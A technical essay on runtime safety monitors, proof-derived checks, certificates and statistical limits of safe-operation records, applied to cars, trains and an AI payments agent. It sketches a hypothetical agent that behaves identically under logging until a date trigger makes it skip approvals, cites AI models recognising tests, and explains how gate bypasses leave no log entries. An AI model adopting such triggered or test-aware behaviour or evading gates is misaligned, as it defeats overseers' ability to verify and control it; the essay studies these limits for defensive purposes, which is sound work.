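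According to *Forward Invariant Cuts to Simplify Proofs of Safety* (Aréchiga, Kapinski and colleagues, 2015), a proof of permanent safety needs a set that contains the starting states, excludes the unsafe ones and is invariant. A monitor can establish the first property by certifying that the latest state, taken as the starting state, lies in the set. The other two must be proved about a model, and no number of certified steps can replace that proof. The latest certified state must also still be the current one. Because an old certificate stays valid after newer states exist, He and Yu require a separate check of this before an agent acts.

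With a gate in place, the payments assistant's safe region is itself invariant. The gate can refuse any transfer, a refusal leaves the state unchanged, and the midnight reset can only lower the total. If every transfer passes through the gate and the gate works correctly, the cap will continue to hold.

This works because a payment normally has nothing like a braking distance. It would have one if the bank carried out transfers an hour after accepting them and the state counted only completed transfers. With 70 euros sent and another 40 pending, the total would be within the cap but certain to exceed it, unless midnight came first or someone could still cancel the transfer. The firm can fix this by counting each transfer as soon as the bank accepts it.

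## Carrying a proof about a model over to the running system

Before anyone builds the braking car, a theorem prover can show that a mathematical model of it never hits the wall. The real car may still hit the wall if its tyres slip, a sensor misreads the distance, or the programmer made a mistake in the controller.

ModelPlex is a method for checking, while a system runs, that it still behaves like the model in the proof. Mitsch and Platzer introduced it in 2014, and the longer *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) automates more of the work. The method starts from a proved statement of the form

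$$A \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\;S,$$

which means that if $A$ holds at the start, $S$ holds no matter how many times the controller makes a choice (ctrl) and the physical world responds (plant). Platzer, in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, lists what a monitor can do about each part. If $A$ is false, it keeps the system switched off. If the controller makes a choice that the model doesn't allow, it overrides the choice. Physics has no source code to inspect, so the monitor can only compare what happened with the model and trigger a fallback if they differ. Monitoring $S$ itself is pointless, because by the time $S$ fails the car has hit the wall. Waiting until the car leaves the invariant set is little better, since from there even full braking may not prevent the crash.

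### Three monitors

The car's controller reads the sensors, chooses an acceleration, and does the same again 0.1 seconds later. ModelPlex adds three checks to this cycle.

| Monitor | Question | What passing it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor, after each cycle | Could the model have gone from the previous readings to the current ones? | If the run began in an allowed state and every step so far has passed, the current state is safe and lies in the invariant set |
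| Controller monitor, before the choice takes effect | Does the model allow this choice in this state? | If the current state lies in the invariant set, the safety proof covers the choice |
| Prediction monitor, before the choice takes effect | Will the system stay in the invariant set until the next cycle, even if the physics departs from the model by a stated amount? | If the current state lies in the invariant set, the system stays there until the next cycle, provided that the departure is no larger than stated and the cycle starts on time |

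The model monitor checks only what has already happened, and only at the moments when the sensors took readings. Mitsch and Platzer point out that nothing can be guaranteed between readings if the real system may deviate from the model without limit. The prediction monitor therefore needs a stated limit on that deviation.

### Deriving the monitors by proof

Engineers can easily make mistakes when writing these checks by hand. In Mitsch and Platzer's main example, a water tank, the model resets a timer to 0 in every cycle. The timer has been running by the time the monitor runs its check, so the correct condition is that the timer reads between 0 and the length of a cycle. An engineer could mistakenly require it to read 0. ModelPlex avoids such mistakes because a theorem prover derives the conditions from the model.

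The same derivation works for the car. Let $d$ and $v$ be the distance and speed at one reading, $d^+$ and $v^+$ the values at the next, $a^+$ the acceleration chosen in between, and $t^+$ the time that has passed. The model always allows full braking. It allows any acceleration from $-b$ to $A$ if $d > D(v)$, where $D(v)$ is the distance that the braking condition requires before the car may speed up for one more cycle. (A stopped car needs its own rule, which is left out here.) The model monitor comes out in five steps:

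1. Start with the claim that some run of the model leads from the old readings to the new ones. In the prover's logic this is $\langle(\text{ctrl};\text{plant})^*\rangle(x = x^+)$, where $x$ stands for all the variables. It is exactly the right condition, but too hard to evaluate in a moving car.
2. Replace "any number of cycles" with one cycle.
3. Replace the controller with its conditions, so that the claim becomes "there is an acceleration that the model allows, and it leads to the new readings". The readings include the acceleration, so the prover fills in $a^+$.
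4. Replace the differential equations with their solution after some time, and fill in $t^+$ for that time.
5. Drop whatever the prover can show to be true for all values. The rest is the monitor.

For the car, the rest is

$$\begin{aligned} & a^+ = -b \quad\text{or}\quad \big(d > D(v)\ \text{ and } -b \le a^+ \le A\big),\\ & v^+ = v + a^+t^+, \qquad d^+ = d - v\,t^+ - \tfrac12 a^+ (t^+)^2,\\ & v \ge 0, \qquad v^+ \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon. \end{aligned}$$

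The first line, which doesn't involve the physics, is the core of the controller monitor.

The conditions on which the prover gets stuck are the intended result here, although getting stuck normally means that a proof has failed. Mitsch and Platzer describe them as goals that stay open in the offline proof and that monitoring then proves online, for the current run only. Each proof step replaces a formula with one that is equivalent to it or implies it, so readings that satisfy the last formula also satisfy the first. The reverse need not be true, so the monitor may raise a false alarm, but it can't accept a system step that the model doesn't allow.

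In 2016 the prover KeYmaera X derived controller monitors for four models, including a cruise control and a robot that avoids obstacles. Each monitor took 0.3 to 23.4 seconds to derive and contained 12 to 163 operators. Model monitors were harder to derive. An older version of the software produced one with 19,850 operators for a speed-limit controller, but this took many manual steps. KeYmaera X could not yet handle the differential inequalities required for prediction monitors.

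### The car on ice

Suppose the car is 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s and its controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². $D(10)$ is about 14.0 m, so the controller monitor allows it. After 0.1 seconds the sensors read 10.2 m/s and 13.99 m, as the model predicts, so the model monitor passes the step. $D(10.2)$ is about 14.55 m, more than the 13.99 m left, so the controller monitor now allows only full braking.

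But there is ice on the road, and the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4. After another 0.1 seconds the speed should be 9.8 m/s, but the sensors read 9.9. The model monitor detects the mismatch at the first opportunity, but the car now needs 16.3 m to stop and has only 13.0 m, so it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The monitor can trigger the fallback, but this doesn't help because the fallback is full braking and the car is already braking fully.

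A prediction monitor looks ahead by one cycle. If the real acceleration can exceed the chosen one by up to $\delta$, the car stays in the invariant set until the next cycle if

$$d - v\varepsilon - \tfrac12(a^+ + \delta)\,\varepsilon^2 \ \ge\ \frac{\big(v + (a^+ + \delta)\,\varepsilon\big)^2}{2b}.$$

If $\delta = 1$ m/s² and the car is moving at 10 m/s, 14.1 m from the wall, the controller monitor would still allow it to accelerate at 2 m/s², since 14.1 is more than 14.0. The prediction monitor would not, because in the worst case the car would have 13.1 m left and need 13.3 m to stop.

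The prediction monitor would not have saved the car on the ice either. It allows the acceleration at 15 m because the invariant set assumes that the car can brake at 4 m/s² from the next cycle on. The engineer has to include any lasting weakness of the brakes in the model itself. If the model lets full braking mean anything from 3 to 5 m/s², the invariant set requires 16.7 m at 10 m/s, and a car that has stayed in it is never 15 m from the wall at that speed. Mitsch and Platzer recommend building expected disturbances into the model for another reason: a monitor for an exact model would trigger the fallback at every small sensor error.

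A simulation of the water tank tested the model monitor and the controller monitor with a controller that pumped in too much water. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor rejected an unsafe inflow, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, slightly more water flowed in than the controller had commanded. The controller monitor could not detect this because the commanded inflow was acceptable. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, when the next cycle began. The tank did not overflow because the disturbance was small.

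### From a formula to machine code

The derived monitor is a formula about real numbers, and a computer can't store most real numbers exactly. A rounding error could make 14.01 m appear greater than $D(v)$ when it is slightly less. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs from the model down to the program that the processor runs.

VeriPhy takes a proved model and an untrusted controller and builds a *sandbox* around the controller. The sandbox checks the starting condition, runs the controller, and checks its choice, replacing it with a fallback if it fails the check. It then carries out the choice, reads the sensors, compares the readings with the model, and starts again. It stores each number as an interval that is certain to contain the true value. The comparison $d > D(v)$ counts as true only if the lowest possible $d$ is above the highest possible $D(v)$,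 so rounding can make the monitor more cautious but never more permissive. A compiler that has been proved correct then turns the sandbox into machine code.

Bohrer and colleagues list what must still be trusted: the cores of two proof assistants (about 12,000 lines in total), definitions translated by hand from one to the other, a handwritten parser, the arithmetic solver, and the assumption that the untrusted controller can't write to the sandbox's memory.

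Their first robot drove in a straight line, slowly enough for the model to treat stopping as instantaneous. It therefore only had to be at least $\varepsilon V$ from an obstacle, the distance it covers in one cycle at top speed $V$. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the code ran on a robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. A year later, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, applied the method to a simulated vehicle that accelerates and follows curved paths. They also proved that the model always leaves the vehicle a way to reach its next waypoint, because a robot that never moves is safe but useless. In the simulation, more aggressive controllers violated the model's assumptions more often.

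The 2019 guarantees assume perfect sensing and can fail without it. Suppose the car's distance sensor always reads 5 m too much. When the car is 11 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, no braking can prevent the crash, but the sensor reads 16 m and the controller monitor allows the car to accelerate. The model monitor doesn't detect the error either, because it compares the change in distance with the speed, and a constant error cancels out of that change.

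### Certified Control

For a self-driving car, finding the distance to the nearest obstacle is usually harder than deciding when to brake. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that a monitor for such a car should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions, and that a monitor with its own perception can't do all three. In snow, for example, LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, picks up reflections from snowflakes. A monitor that treats every nearby reflection as an obstacle will stop the car on an empty road, and one that ignores scattered reflections may miss a motorcycle. A monitor that can tell snow from motorcycles is probably too complex to verify.

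One solution is to have the untrusted main controller do the perception and send the monitor its evidence in a certificate. Each certificate contains the proposed action, sensor readings digitally signed by the sensor, and, where necessary, an interpretation of the readings, such as where the lane lines are. The monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the check fails.

To drive straight ahead in snow, the controller removes the readings it attributes to snowflakes and submits the others. The monitor checks that

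- every submitted point is at least the stopping distance away;
- the points reach all four edges of the lane's cross-section;
- the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

A laser pulse that returns from 20 m away met no reflecting object on the way. If the points on a line are at most $\delta$ apart, any object wider than $\delta$ must cover at least one of them and shorten that reading. So no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be closer than the stopping distance. The controller can't hide such an obstacle by omitting readings, because that would leave a gap larger than permitted, and it can't invent readings because it can't forge the signature.

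Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates when the road behind the confetti was clear. When they altered the controller so that it filtered out the cables as well, the monitor found the holes and rejected the certificates. They proved by hand that the monitor's 32 lines of code meet their specification. The controller's part took 2,162 lines, all but 98 of them from two general-purpose libraries. The test car did not sign its LiDAR readings, but in a separate test, signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds.

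The certificate doesn't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, thin pole. A bug in the controller can stop the car on a clear road, because the monitor blocks even a safe action if it lacks a good certificate. Jackson and colleagues concede that this is a problem where stopping is dangerous.

Their second certificate was for lane lines. The monitor checked that the proposed lines were parallel and the right distance apart, then used conventional image processing to look for matching marks in the camera image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driving system, the monitor caught several errors in lane detection. It also rejected correct lines when the paint had faded or other cars covered the markings. Jackson and colleagues call this certificate inherently less trustworthy than the LiDAR one, because a lane line is a social convention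 and not a physical obstacle.

A third certificate combined the two sensors. It was a response to a video of a Tesla almost driving into a concrete barrier, presumably because its vision system had mistaken a reflection along the barrier for a lane line. The controller now had to add LiDAR points along each line, and the monitor checked that they lay on the ground. In a test, the monitor rejected two strips of tape, one on the floor and one on a raised platform, that looked like a normal lane to the camera. But the monitor used the controller's ground plane without checking it, so the program that calculated it still had to be trusted.

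### Checking railway signs

In *Certified control for train sign classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2025) applied the idea to a freight locomotive in a shunting yard. A neural network looks for three signs, one that means "stop" and two that permit movement. All three show a pair of similar shapes and differ only in the angle, which is 0 degrees for "stop" and 45 or 90 degrees for the others.

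The certificate consists of the image, the name of the sign and a box around the sign. The checker cuts out the box, converts it to grey and traces the outlines in it. It accepts the certificate if two separate outlines have nearly the same area and direction and their angle is within 18 degrees of the expected one. The check takes about 0.7 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 8 for the network.

Few labelled railway images exist, so Roßbach and Leuschel pasted 74,935 signs onto frames from videos of train journeys, after blurring, darkening or otherwise degrading many of them. They tested three sizes of the YOLOv8 network.

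| Network | Wrong detections without → with checker | Correct detections without → with checker | Correct detections rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 17,440 → 1 | 40,563 → 32,902 | 18.9% |
| Small | 3,044 → 1 | 49,052 → 39,843 | 18.8% |
| Medium | 10,135 → 0 | 41,598 → 37,793 | 9.1% |

The checker removed practically all the wrong detections, along with up to almost a fifth of the correct ones. The published recall (the share of real signs found) falls by only two to five percentage points, but that calculation appears to leave the rejected signs out of the total.

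If the checker rejects a correct "track free" sign, the locomotive waits unnecessarily, but if it rejects a correct "stop" sign and the system then behaves as if there were no sign, the locomotive may drive on. Treating every rejected detection as a possible stop sign would be safer. Roßbach and Leuschel suggest braking when the track plan shows a sign where the system has found none. This would also help with signs that the network never detects, which numbered between about 17,000 and 23,000 in the test, depending on the network.

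The checker had not yet been verified, and it relies on an unverified image-processing library. All the pasted signs came from a few base images, so the test shows little about how well the checker would work with dirt, snow or a bent sign in a real yard.

### When is checking easier than finding?

ModelPlex and Certified Control both assume that a simple program can check a complex one's results. This is true for the braking condition, because the monitor needs only a few multiplications to compare $d$ with $D(v)$, and the work grows in proportion to the length of the formula. Deciding whether such a formula holds for all values can take doubly exponential time, but the prover does that once, before the car moves.

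The LiDAR certificate keeps most of this advantage. Measuring gaps between points is easy, unlike separating snowflakes from branches, and a theorem connects the gaps to the claim about obstacles. The stop-sign checker has no theorem connecting two tilted outlines to a stop sign. A detection means that the image shows a stop sign, but the checker confirms only that the box contains two similar shapes at about the right angle. One of the wrong detections it accepted met every condition but was not the sign in question. The check takes little computation partly because it establishes less than the detection does, so the case for relying on it is statistical. That case depends on the checker having accepted two wrong detections out of about 30,600, and on how closely the test images resemble a real yard.

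It also matters whether the claim is that something is present or absent. A network that reports a sign can give the sign's location in the image as evidence, but one that reports no sign has nothing to put in a certificate. LiDAR can support "no obstacle" because its readings can cover the whole lane. A camera image also covers the lane, but a patch of pixels without a recognisable pedestrian doesn't prove that nobody is there.

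Some controllers produce no evidence. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a controller whose decisions can be justified by a logical argument. For example, a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands does not output the positions of the lane lines, so a monitor has no intermediate result to check.

Finally, the checker reads the same sensors as the controller, and a signed reading can still be wrong. If a laser pulse passes through a glass door and reflects off the wall behind it, the reading is genuine and the certificate is valid, but the reading misses the door. Glare that hides a sign from the network also hides it from the checker. The test with the raised tape worked because the monitor had readings from a second sensor that the trick used on the camera did not affect. Jackson and colleagues suggest going further by giving the monitor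 its own sensor, with the controller only directing where it points. The monitor could stay simple, and a single faulty sensor would no longer give both programs the same wrong reading.

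## Why a certified past does not guarantee a safe future

Suppose the sensors and logs are accurate, and a checker has accepted a certificate for each of the payments assistant's thousand transfers. The firm would like to conclude that the next transfers will also follow the rules. The certificates establish only "safe up to step 1,000", so the firm needs four more premises:

- The system is the same: its software still behaves as it did during the certified run.
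- The environment is the same: the outside facts that the safety argument relies on still hold.
- The safe region is invariant: with this system, environment and gate, no step leads out of it.
- Enforcement continues: the gate still checks every transfer before it goes out.

Given these premises, the current state lies in the safe region, so the next one does too, and so does every state after that. The argument uses only the current state. The firm needs the chain of certificates to establish what that state is, but a chain of ten would establish it as well as a chain of a thousand.

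### One premise fails at a time

Suppose the vendor updates the software that connects the assistant to the bank, and the new version resends a transfer if the bank is slow to reply. The assistant has sent 40 euros today and proposes an approved transfer of 45. The gate allows it because the total would be 85, but the bank is slow to reply and the software sends the transfer twice, so 130 euros leave the account in all. Only the system has changed, since the bank was sometimes slow before the update and the gate still checks every transfer.

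The environment can change while all the software stays the same. Suppose a supplier moves to Britain and starts to bill in pounds. The gate treats every amount as euros, which was correct when all bills were in euros. It allows an approved transfer of 90, which costs the firm 103.50 euros at 1.15 euros to the pound.

The region is not invariant if the total leaves out pending transfers, as with the bank that carried out transfers an hour after accepting them. Suppose the assistant has always been able to schedule payments, and on the 1st of the month it schedules two approved payments of 60 euros for the 15th. The gate allows both, and two weeks later the bank pays out 120 euros. The only change since the certified run is that the assistant scheduled two large payments for the same day, which it had never done before.

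Finally, suppose the assistant has occasionally proposed an oversized transfer, and the gate has always blocked it. Then the gate's server crashes. The bank connection lets transfers through whenever the gate doesn't respond, so an oversized transfer of 140 euros goes out.

The thousand certificates remain valid in all four cases, because they describe transfers that did follow the rules.

### Two agents with the same log

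Agents A and B pay bills for two similar firms, each with a monitor but no gate. Both agents wait for an approval before every transfer, but agent B's program contains an extra condition that will make it stop waiting from 1 March. By 28 February, both agents have made the same thousand transfers at the same times with the same approvals. Their logs are identical, and so are their certificates, which are all valid, even though only agent A's firm will be safe on 1 March.

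The two agents have indistinguishable logs, so neither a better monitor nor another thousand transfers in February would help. Agent B need not be malicious, since a programming error that shows up only on 29 February would have the same effect. Checking that the installed software file was unchanged would not have protected the firm either, because nobody changed agent B's program.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove a general result of this kind. They ask whether a monitor can certify that an AI system has not drifted from the goal that an authorised person set. Let $\sigma$ be the system's complete internal record, including all its inputs, outputs and logs, and let $E$ be the environment. The drift $\delta(\sigma, E)$ is zero if the system still pursues the authorised goal and positive if it doesn't. The proof takes three steps:

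1. Suppose two possible runs leave the same record $\sigma$ in environments $E$ and $E'$, with $\delta(\sigma, E) = 0$ but $\delta(\sigma, E') > 0$.
2. A monitor that reads only the record is a function of $\sigma$, so it gives the same answer for both runs.
3. The correct answers differ, so the monitor is wrong about at least one run.

The proof applies to any monitor, regardless of how it works or how much computing power it has. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record.

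The proof's result depends on whether such a pair of runs exists, and Li and colleagues stress that someone has to show this for each deployment. Their example is a coding agent that has to update a particular service and reaches it through an alias, a name that stands for the service's real address. If the alias secretly points to a different service, the agent's commands and the replies it gets can be the same as if it pointed to the right one. The record therefore can't show whether the agent updated the right service, but an authenticated identity for the target can.

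In general, extra information $Z$ makes a correct verdict possible exactly when all possible runs with the same record and the same $Z$ agree on the fact at issue. The abstraction map had to meet the same condition, but when it failed, the firm could fix it by keeping a fact the monitor had discarded. Here the monitor already keeps the whole record, which does not contain enough information for a correct verdict.

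For agents A and B, the fact at issue lies in the future, and $Z$ could be the text of their programs. A reader might find the condition about 1 March in an ordinary program, but a similar condition in a language model could be spread over billions of numerical weights and be much harder to find.

### Why no algorithm can answer "forever" for every program

Even a monitor that can read the whole program faces a limit. Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. This is the halting problem. Li and colleagues use it to show that no algorithm can decide, for every system in a broad class, whether the system will keep its goal forever:

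1. Take any program $P$ and any input $x$. Build a system that starts with the authorised goal, which tells it to take action 0 at every step.
2. At each step, the system also simulates one instruction of $P$ running on $x$. If the simulated program halts, the system switches permanently to another goal, which tells it to take action 1.
3. The system therefore keeps its original goal forever exactly when $P$ never halts on $x$.
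4. An algorithm that always gave a correct answer about the goal would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The system in this proof resembles agent B, but with a computation in place of the date. No general method can predict whether that computation will ever finish. Combining several verification programs doesn't help, because a single program could simulate them all.

The theorem rules out only an algorithm that handles every system in a class containing all these simulators, always finishes, is never wrong and answers for an unlimited future. It does not show that no AI system can be certified. Li and colleagues list several ways to relax these requirements.

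One way around the theorem is to set a time limit. The theorem concerns deterministic systems in a fixed environment, so a program can simulate any stated number of steps and check the result. Another is to let the certifier abstain unless it finds a proof, much as an engineer who finds no barrier certificate concludes nothing about safety.

Restricting the class of systems also helps. The simulators have unlimited memory, whereas the payments rules have only 20,002 safe states, and a program can check every transition between them. (Every real computer has finite memory too, but for a large one the number of possible states is far too big for such a check.)

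The theorem also doesn't apply to enforced limits. If a gate blocks action 1, the combined system never carries out that action, whether or not $P$ halts. The system's goal may still change, but the change can't lead to action 1.

### What a thousand safe transfers are worth

A record that proves nothing about the next transfer might still make safety probable. Suppose every transfer has the same unknown probability $p$ of breaking a rule, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ transfers without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

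$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For a thousand transfers, the bound is 0.3%. At that rate the firm would expect three violations in the next thousand, so its clean record is weaker evidence than it looks.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to safety tests of AI models. The widely used AdvBench test has 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful response to any of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.57%. Kaur calculates that this result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. A clean result is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones.

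Some systems need extremely low failure rates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the usual requirement for passenger aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. But by the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating it takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single aircraft.

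In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for an even stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once every ten billion hours, so the expected wait for a first failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy under test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

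They also considered whether fixing bugs during testing could shorten the time needed. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

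Butler and Finelli found one exception: systems that receive inputs rarely but take little time to test. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. A payments assistant that pays one bill a day might qualify, if each test ran that fast and someone could supply several hundred million realistic bills.

### Adding what the firm believed beforehand

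The $3/n$ bound ignores everything the firm knew about the assistant before its first transfer. Littlewood and Strigini show how much this matters. If an observer starts with no information about the failure rate and then sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run safely for a given number of hours has a 50% chance of running safely for as many hours again. Similarly, after a thousand safe transfers, there is a 50% chance that the next thousand will all be safe and a 17% chance that the next 5,000 will be. A much stronger conclusion requires a strong prior belief that the system is safe, and a justification for that belief.

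Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, start only from the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. They assume nothing about how often a fault would cause an accident if there is one, and calculate confidence for the worst case. If the prior probability of no dangerous faults is 90%, past safe operation supports at least 94% confidence that the system will run safely for a further period five times as long. For the payments assistant, this means 5,000 more transfers.

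To see where the 94% comes from, suppose the assistant does have a fault. If the fault often caused violations, the first thousand transfers would probably have revealed it. If it caused them extremely rarely, the next 5,000 transfers would probably be safe anyway. The worst case lies between these, at about one violation in 2,700 transfers. A faulty assistant of this kind has a 69% chance of getting through the first thousand transfers and a 16% chance of getting through the next 5,000. The probability that those 5,000 are all safe, given that the first thousand were, is

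$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.69 \times 0.16}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.69} \approx 0.94.$$

The table gives the prior probability of no faults that a firm would need to be 95% confident after a thousand safe transfers.

| Further transfers, all safe with 95% confidence | Prior probability of no faults needed |
|---|---|
| 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 82% |
| 5,000 | 92% |
| 100,000 | 95% |

The safe record provides much of the assurance the firm needs for the next 200 transfers, but practically none for the next 100,000. For those, the firm has to be about 95% confident before it starts.

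Bishop and colleagues developed the method for introducing self-driving vehicles gradually. With the same 90% prior and a fleet of constant size, two safe months support about 94% confidence in the next ten. If new vehicles join at a constant rate, the fleet covers more miles each month, so one safe year supports only about another year and a half. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) interprets aircraft certification similarly. Regulators initially need confidence only for the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying, and those months then provide evidence for the next six.

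### What the statistics assume

Bishop and colleagues' model requires that neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes. Future trips must also resemble past ones, so a summer of safe driving is not a suitable sample for the winter. Accidents on different trips must be roughly independent, and there must have been none so far, because a single accident refutes the hypothesis of no faults. The first two conditions are the premises that the system and the environment stay the same, so the statistical argument can't establish them.

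Agent B doesn't satisfy these conditions. Its chance of a violation is zero through 28 February and high from 1 March, so no constant $p$ describes it, and its safe transfers in February are not a sample of its behaviour in March. Kaur raises a related problem with AI models that recognise when they are being tested. If such a model follows one strategy throughout the test, 520 good answers may reflect a single decision rather than 520 independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if tests may be correlated and the other evidence is weak, a sufficiently cautious assessor should become less confident as successful tests accumulate.

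A company would need about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars cause no more deaths than human drivers in the United States. Jackson and colleagues point out that any change to the code invalidates the evidence from miles already driven. This includes bug fixes because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, a fix can introduce a new fault.

But discarding all the old evidence after every change seems too strict. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much of it an assessor can keep. In their example, an unchanged vehicle moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count as much as about 120 summer ones. More winter driving soon stops helping, because the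 assessor remains unsure whether the seasons are comparable.

Such calculations are useful if their assumptions are published with the results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which gives statistical bounds on whether an AI agent will complete a dangerous task within a limited number of attempts, warns against presenting the bounds as unconditional safety claims. They depend on assumptions that audits don't test, and they can change a great deal if those assumptions change.

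### What happened and what could happen

Wang (2026), in *Matoi*, a system for authorising the actions of AI agents, defines the difference between evidence about the past and evidence about the future. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of all traces that an action could produce within a stated time and range of effects. A prospective certificate provides a set $U$ with

$$\mathcal{T} \subseteq U,$$

so that anything that could happen lies within $U$. If $U$ also lies within what the firm permits, the action is safe. The record of what the agent actually attempted and did is a different object, which Wang calls observed lineage. Each observed trace is one member of $\mathcal{T}$. Observing more of them can reveal that $\mathcal{T}$ is larger than someone thought, but can't show that nothing else is in it. For that, someone has to analyse the program or contain it. A signature on the certificate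 identifies who issued it, but doesn't prove that $\mathcal{T} \subseteq U$.

Wang also gives a condition for reusing an old prospective certificate. Let $D$ be the list of facts on which the bound depends, such as the amount and destination of a payment. If the certificate is otherwise still valid and every fact in $D$ has the same value as before, the bound still holds. A program can therefore check for "same system" and "same environment" before each action by comparing these values. However, the comparison misses changes in any relevant fact omitted from $D$. In the example of the British supplier, it would catch the change only if $D$ included the currency.

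In Wang's main example, a support agent refunds a customer $73 and notifies an internal helpdesk. The current limit is $80 per refund.

| What changes after the analysis | Old bound on effects | Permission to act |
|---|---|---|
| The colour theme of a dashboard | still holds | unchanged, but the gate still checks current permissions and the remaining budget |
| The notification now goes outside the firm | needs a new analysis | refused, because the approval doesn't cover that destination |
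| The limit falls to 40 dollars | still holds | refused |
| Someone replaces the program that carries out the steps | may still hold | refused, unless the original approval allowed a replacement |
| The confirmation of the refund gets lost | doesn't show whether the refund went through | the agent must find out before it tries again |

If the limit falls to 40 dollars, the agent will still do exactly what the analysis predicted, but it will no longer have permission. Even a perfect prediction therefore cannot replace checking the current rules just before the action.

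### A gate does not have to predict the agent

The strongest reply is that a firm doesn't need to know what its agent will do if it can limit the agent's actions. If both firms in the thought experiment had a gate, agent B would propose its first unapproved transfer on 1 March and the gate would block it. The rule would hold for both firms, although neither could tell from its log which agent it had.

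Wang proves a general version of this under four conditions:

- Every action that matters passes through the gate. This is called *complete mediation*.
- The gate's check is correct, given everything that has already happened.
- The action that takes effect is exactly the one the gate checked.
- Actions, budgets and changes of permission follow a single order. Otherwise two transfers of 60 euros could both pass because the gate checked each before counting the other.

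The proof is an induction like the one for certified runs. It doesn't refer to the agent, so some guarantees hold for any model behind a gate.

With the gate, the firm therefore no longer has to assume that the agent stays the same. The gate itself and the connection to the bank must still work as they did, as the duplicated transfer showed, but they are much simpler than a language model. Bishop and colleagues consider a substantial prior probability of no faults plausible for a very simple safety monitor, though not for complex software based on machine learning. The firm could therefore apply their method to its gate, but it should count attempts to break the rules, because harmless transfers show that the gate allows permitted actions but don't test whether it blocks forbidden ones.

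The other three premises are still needed. The environment matters less, because the gate applies the same rules whatever emails the agent reads, but the amounts must still be in euros and the approvals must still come from the approver. The safe region must still be invariant, which for a gate means that refusing an action must always be safe. Refusal was not enough in the scheduled-payments example, because by the 15th the gate had no action left to refuse. The gate also enforces only the written rules, and Wang lists phishing that complies with the policy among the remaining problems.

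Future safety now depends mostly on continued enforcement, and the gate's own log provides little evidence of that. A transfer that bypasses the gate leaves no entry in the log, so a firm with a bypass and a firm without one can have identical logs. Li and colleagues' first result applies again, but this time the missing information is easy to get because the bank's statement lists every transfer, including those that never reached the gate.

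## Guarantees for a limited time ahead

A gate can protect the firm's account by refusing transfers, because a refusal leaves the money where it was. But if a monitor only refused commands to a moving car, the car would still roll on towards the wall. The monitor has to predict the car's motion so that it can take over while braking still helps. No algorithm can predict the behaviour of every program over unlimited time, but predicting the next few seconds is often manageable.

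The *reachable set* for a horizon of $h$ steps contains every state that the system could enter during those steps. If $f(x, u, w)$ is the next state after command $u$ and disturbance $w$ in state $x$, the monitor computes

$$R_0 = \{x_{\text{now}}\}, \qquad R_{k+1} = \{\, f(x, u, w) : x \in R_k,\ u \in U,\ w \in W \,\},$$

where $U$ contains the possible commands and $W$ the possible disturbances. It then checks that $R_0, \ldots, R_h$ all lie in the safe region. The exact sets are usually hard to compute, so monitors use larger and simpler ones, such as boxes. This can cause false alarms, but it can't hide a danger if the model is right.

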